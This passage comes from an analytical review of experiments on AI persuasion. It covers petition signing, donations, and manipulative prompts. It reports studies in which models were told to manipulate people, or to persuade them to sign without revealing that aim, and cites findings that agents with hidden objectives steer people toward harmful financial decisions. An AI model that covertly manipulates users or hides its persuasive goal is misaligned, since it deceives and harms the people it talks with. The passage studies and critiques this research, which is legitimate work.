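The paper therefore reports a clear advantage on two of twelve outcomes. That is a poor return for a prompt that more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies, but it doesn't show that the techniques are useless. With 10,101 participants spread over three subjects and three conditions, each group had about 1,100 people. For a yes-or-no outcome on which people split evenly, the smallest difference that groups of this size can reliably detect is

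2.8 × 50 × √(2 / 1,100) ≈ 6 percentage points

The figure is higher for the two belief outcomes because each included only some of these people, depending on their starting beliefs. The experiments could easily have missed a gain of 3 or 4 percentage points, which would matter to a fraudster.

The contrast between the prompts was also weaker than it sounds. Every conversation had at least five turns. If manipulative replies occurred independently of one another, then over five replies

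1 − (1 − 0.303)⁵ ≈ 84%

of people would meet at least one when the prompt named the techniques, and about 37% when it gave only the goal. The real shares are probably lower, since such replies tend to cluster in particular conversations. Even so, the experiment compared frequent manipulation with occasional manipulation, not with none.

It is also uncertain whether the named techniques produced the advantages in finance and health. The goal-only prompt banned deception, which could have made the model more careful in its claims. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that, in health, the model's safeguards also made it stick closely to the information it had been given. Participants found it more repetitive and less engaging on health than on the other subjects. A list of techniques might help such a model simply by giving it something else to say.

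According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), Sabour and colleagues found that conversational agents with hidden objectives could steer people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions even when the agents' instructions specified no tactics. A developer who checks only for prompts that name manipulative techniques would miss such agents.

### Fear, guilt and the missing experiment

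Akbulut and colleagues also found that people's beliefs and behaviour tended to change less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt. Beliefs tended to change more when the model spoke ill of others or cast doubt on people's surroundings. This does not establish that appealing to fear makes a model less persuasive, because a model may do so when a listener is already resisting, and the resistance would then explain both the appeal and the poor result. The researchers also tested many of these correlations without correcting for the number of tests, so some are probably due to chance.

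Researchers would have to randomly assign fear appeals to find out whether fear persuades. The DeepMind prompt offered a set of techniques, so it can't isolate the effect of any one. Anthropic's expert prompt mixed emotion with logic and credibility, and the no-facts prompts encouraged emotional appeals only by removing evidence. In Britain, a prompt that told the model to use stories did less well than the information prompt, but that comparison doesn't test emotion directly either, because a dull story can stir less emotion than a frightening statistic.

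A direct test could use a four-group design like the one suggested earlier for expert roles: a plain prompt, an information prompt, and each of these with an added instruction to evoke a particular feeling. Researchers would also need to count the factual claims in each group, because a model that uses words to evoke feeling may have fewer left for evidence. Fear, guilt, hope and sympathy would each need a separate test, since a prompt that works with one may fail with another.

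## Prompts that aim at action: petitions and donations

Most of the experiments so far measured what people thought after a conversation. Campaigns usually also need people to do something, such as sign a petition or give money. In September 2025 and March 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran two experiments on whether a chatbot can get people to do this, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults in the UK. The information prompt, which had been so effective at changing attitudes in the earlier British experiments, had no advantage at collecting signatures in the first experiment and came last of eight in the second.

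### From conversation to signature

A computer assigned each participant one of eight real petitions from campaigning organisations, such as the Woodland Trust, which wants governments to protect trees, or Refugee Action, which wants people seeking asylum to have the right to work. Participants rated their support for the petition and for the organisation on seven-point scales, then talked to a model for 2 to 10 turns (4.9 on average, or about seven minutes). The model was instructed to persuade the person to sign without revealing that aim.

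After the conversation, participants gave both ratings again and could say whether they wanted to sign. Those who did could open the petition website, enter their first and last names and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation, and click to sign. The researchers counted only people who completed every step, which is a stricter test than asking people in a survey whether they would sign.

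About a fifth of participants were assigned to a control group, which chatted with a model about fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners and then had the same opportunity to sign. Because the control group never discussed the petition, the measured effect combines the effect of persuasion with any effect of simply discussing the petition for a few minutes. Researchers could have separated the two by adding a group that discussed the petition impartially.

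Persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The researchers reviewed earlier randomised experiments on petitions and found that these effects were comparable to, and often larger than, those of other methods, including face-to-face canvassing.

Persuasion had less effect on actions that required money or effort than on signing petitions. In the first experiment, participants could donate part of a bonus of between 50p and £4 to the organisation. They could also raise 3p for it with each click on the screen, up to 100 clicks. Persuasion raised the average donation by 8p and the average number of clicks by 2.3, worth about 7p. The effect on clicking was no longer significant when the researchers left out a petition about child poverty.

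### Facts against a pool of 200 prompts

The first experiment had 8,000 participants and five models. Some participants talked to a model given the information prompt, and others to a model given a version of it that asked for facts about the organisation instead of the issue. The rest talked to a model given a persuasion prompt drawn from a set of 200 randomly generated ones.

The pool gives a benchmark for how well a varied set of persuasion prompts works on average. It can't be used to tell which prompts are good, because splitting about 2,100 people among 200 prompts leaves fewer than a dozen for each.

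The information prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the pool. On signing, it achieved about 12 points and the pool about 13. If signing had risen in proportion to support, the information prompt's effect would have been

13 × 0.20 / 0.07 ≈ 37 points

A comparison of this size can reliably detect a gap in signing of about 4 points, so either side could still have a small advantage, but not one as large as the advantage on attitudes.

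### Eight strategies for getting a signature

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight strategies from research on what moves people to act. The experiment used four models and had 9,950 participants, with about 1,000 per strategy and 2,000 in the control group. Six of the eight petitions were the same as in the first experiment.

| Strategy | What the prompt asked of the model | Effect on signing (points) |
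|---|---|---|
| Combined | Use any of the seven strategies below, or none | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Win agreement to shared values, then an intention, then a pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Evoke empathy and outrage through vivid images of injustice | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Encourage people to see themselves as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
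| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Information on impact | Give evidence of what one person's action achieves | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Information on the issue | Build a case from facts, evidence and expert findings | 16.2 |

The four strategies with a range in the table fell between commitment escalation and information on the issue. With equal group sizes, the overall effect of 19.7 implies that they averaged

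(8 × 19.7 − 23.7 − 21.2 − 20.6 − 16.2) / 4 ≈ 19.0 points

Every strategy clearly beat the control group, and only 7.5 points separated the best from the worst. The strategies varied more than chance alone would explain (joint test, p = .002), but the true range is probably narrower than 7.5 points. With 1,000 people per strategy and an even split between signing and not signing, each estimate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so eight equally effective prompts would typically span about 4.5 points by chance. The combined prompt's 2.5-point lead over implementation intentions could easily be luck.

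The models seem to have followed their instructions. Participants rated how strongly they had experienced what each strategy was meant to produce, such as having a definite plan or expecting to regret inaction. These ratings were generally highest for the strategy that the model had used, and the combined prompt scored well on almost all of them. The prompts therefore produced noticeably different conversations but similar numbers of signatures.

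One explanation is that the choice of strategy may matter less than spending several minutes discussing the petition with a model told to get a signature. The experiment cannot test this because every strategy was added to the same opening instruction to persuade the person to sign, and no group received that instruction alone. Arguing from facts about the issue did worst, but we don't know whether any of the other strategies did better than simply asking the model to get a signature.

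The new strategies probably explain only part of the rise from 12.8 points in the first experiment to 19.7 in the second. Both experiments used the information prompt, and its effect rose from about 12 points to 16.2. This suggests that about 4 of the 7 extra points probably came from something else, such as the newer models or the two new petitions.

### Are attitudes and action really unrelated?

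Effects on support for the petition varied far more, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some strategies did not significantly change support. Yet even the weakest strategy raised signing by 16 points. A prompt can evidently get people to sign a petition without changing their opinion of it much.

Hackenburg and colleagues report no evidence that effects on attitudes and effects on action are correlated. In the first experiment, the correlation across 15 combinations of model and prompt type was 0.05. In the second, the correlation across the eight strategies was 0.18. They planned only the second analysis in advance.

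Both figures are very uncertain. The standard approximation for the uncertainty of a correlation gives these 95% intervals:

- 15 combinations: −0.47 to 0.55
- 8 strategies: −0.60 to 0.79

The data are therefore compatible with a fairly strong positive relationship, as well as with none or a negative one.

Noise in the estimates also pulls a correlation towards zero. If attitude effects are measured perfectly and signing effects are not, then roughly

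observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the signing effects)

where reliability is the share of the variation between conditions that is real. Each of the 15 combinations had about 430 people, which gives a standard error of up to 2.4 points. Suppose that the true effects on signing had a standard deviation of 2 points. Their reliability would be

2² / (2² + 2.4²) ≈ 0.41

and a true correlation of 0.6 would appear, on average, as 0.38. Noise in the attitude estimates would lower it further.

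The direct comparisons between prompts are better evidence because they rest on thousands of people instead of 8 or 15 data points. In the second experiment, the information prompt was among the best at raising support, but its signing rate was about 4 percentage points below the average of the other seven prompts (rough interval 0.7 to 7.3). For this prompt, ranking by attitude change was misleading about signatures. That is a good reason to measure behaviour directly, but it doesn't show that attitudes and action are unrelated in general.

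Self-reported learning fits the same pattern. Across the 15 combinations, it correlated with effects on support at 0.87 and with effects on signing at −0.15. In the second experiment, the correlations were 0.85 and −0.16. Noise in the signing effects would weaken their correlation with learning, but probably not enough to hide a relationship as strong as the one between learning and support.

An experiment's measure of action can also depend on attitudes. In the public-policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, participants saw a petition that matched their final opinion, and a signature counted only if it supported the side the model had argued for. Participants who still disagreed with the model saw the opposing petition, so their signatures could not count. Both the goal-only prompt and the one that named manipulative techniques produced more signatures than the information cards, but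 part of this gain may reflect changed opinions. The petitions and the non-profits behind them were invented, although participants did not know that. When participants could donate part of their bonus to one of these non-profits, neither prompt had a detectable advantage over the cards.

### Changing minds and mobilising supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference between the effects on attitudes and action to different groups of people responding. Attitude change came mainly from non-supporters, while the effect on signing came mainly from supporters, defined as people who rated the petition above 5 out of 7 before the conversation.

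Political scientists draw a similar distinction between persuading opponents and mobilising people who already agree. In the case of the petition for asylum seekers' right to work, an opponent who hears good evidence about the economy might move from 2 to 4 on the scale. That is a large change in attitude, but someone at 4 is neutral and has little reason to sign. A supporter might stay at 6 throughout and still sign, because the conversation brought up a petition they had never got round to signing. Supporters may therefore need only a nudge to sign now, rather than new facts.

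The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is exploratory. Supporters start near the top of the scale, so their ratings have little room to rise, which alone could make attitude change look concentrated among non-supporters. The researchers checked for this and concluded that it does not explain the pattern. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as how much they trust charities or how often they sign petitions.

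Even if the two groups do respond differently, this does not fully explain why the information prompt came last. The prompt would also have to be particularly poor at mobilising supporters. A direct test would randomly assign people within each group to the information prompt or a planning prompt, and would need enough people to compare the prompts separately in each group.

For someone running a campaign, the difference between the groups matters at least as much as the choice of prompt. A chatbot collecting signatures will probably do best with people who already agree, so those signatures are weak evidence of whether it can persuade anyone else.

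### A model against professional fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the paper with the champion debaters, also includes an experiment on giving money to the charity Save the Children. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. They paid the canvassers £140 an hour and offered prizes of up to £1,000 for the best results.

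Participants had a text conversation with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with a model that discussed a neutral subject. They did not know whether their partner was human. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

| Partner | Participants | Extra donated, compared with control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,528 | 21.3p (16.6 to 26.0) |
| Canvassers | 1,019 | 6.6p (1.5 to 11.6) |

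The model's effect was more than three times the canvassers', but this ratio is imprecise because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5p to 11.6p. The difference between the two effects is more precise, at 14.7p (interval 11.3p to 18.1p). The share of people who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher with the model than with canvassers, and those who donated gave about 13p more on average.

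The researchers prompted Claude to use information on impact, meaning concrete facts about what a donation achieves. They chose this strategy because of the petition experiments, although it was not among the three best strategies there. The result shows that a capable model with this prompt can outperform experienced fundraisers in a text chat, but the researchers did not compare the prompt with another, so they cannot attribute the advantage to it.

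Participants rated the model above the canvassers on all seven single strategies from the petition study. The largest gap was for implementation intentions (15.0 points out of 100), followed by commitment escalation (12.6) and information on impact (10.3). Of these three, the prompt had asked only for information on impact, and it is unclear from the ratings why the model also scored higher on the other two. It may have helped people plan without being told to, or people who felt convinced may have rated it highly on everything, a possibility the researchers raise.

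The setting may also have suited the model, since canvassers had to type each message during the conversation, could not paste in prepared text, and might do better face to face. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus and found no detectable effect of either the model or the canvassers on donations. This matters little for one-off gifts, which the charity keeps, but it's a poor sign for anyone hoping to create regular donors.

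### Tailored donation appeals

Two smaller experiments compared prompts for raising money. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, had GPT-4.5 write short social media posts for six American cancer charities. The generic prompt was to write a persuasive post with a clear request to donate. The personalised prompt added the reader's age group, gender, political leaning and religiosity. Human writers also wrote both kinds of post. Each participant read six posts and divided a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities.

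In the first study, with 658 participants, personalised posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones. In the second, with 642, personalised posts received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts. These averages combine the model's posts with human ones. The second study reused the model's posts from the first, so a better prompt can't explain the new advantage. Some of the gain may have come from changes to the human posts, which members of the public now wrote for readers like themselves, and some may be due to chance. Participants in the second study rated the model's personalised and generic posts almost equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7.

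In both studies, posts written for a different kind of reader raised less money than correctly personalised ones. A charity that relies on guesses about its readers could therefore lose money by tailoring its appeals. But all six posts competed for the same 10 cents, so the experiments mainly show which charity people preferred and give little evidence about whether a prompt increases total giving.

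### Paid attention

One weakness of these studies, and of almost all the evidence on persuasion prompts, is that researchers paid participants for their attention. A participant who finds a chatbot dull will often continue anyway, because leaving means losing the fee. Outside a study, the same person can ignore the message or close the window. Simon argues that being persuasive is easy compared with getting someone's attention.

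The petition website Change.org gives some idea of how unpaid readers respond to AI-drafted petitions. In 2023 the site introduced a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. The tool launched fully in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before it did in Australia. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) used this delay to compare trends in countries with and without the tool. They estimate that the tool wrote over half of the petitions in the countries that had it.

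The typical petition, originally 110 words, became about 54 words longer, and petitions became more alike. Independent raters judged the petitions written with access to the tool to be more persuasive. But the share that reached ten signatures did not rise, and the share that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points, with an interval from −6.4 to 1.3. Readers can therefore rate a text as more persuasive without it attracting more support. These were static texts from an older model, so a conversation with a current chatbot might have a different effect.

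In a conversation, the model also can't use its strategy until someone replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how American campaigns used chatbots to text voters before the November 2026 elections. One firm, Vector Political, reported that over 3 million texts led to over 35,000 conversations, or about 12 per 1,000 texts. The firm had trained its chatbot in deep canvassing, which in Britain changed attitudes less than the plain prompt did.

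Suppose that voters who reply respond to a petition just as the paid participants did. For every 1,000 texts, the additional signatures would be:

- Weakest of the eight prompts: 12 × 0.162 ≈ 1.9
- Strongest of the eight prompts: 12 × 0.237 ≈ 2.8
- Weakest prompt with twice as many replies: 24 × 0.162 ≈ 3.9

Doubling the number of replies would therefore help more than switching from the worst prompt to the best. The cost of reaching people also reduces the financial advantage of using a model. Simon cites an estimate that, with that cost included, a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for traditional methods.

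Voters also choose whether to answer a campaign's text, and many who do may already sympathise with the campaign. If they resemble the supporters in the petition experiments, a chatbot could get a fair number of them to act but would change few of their minds.
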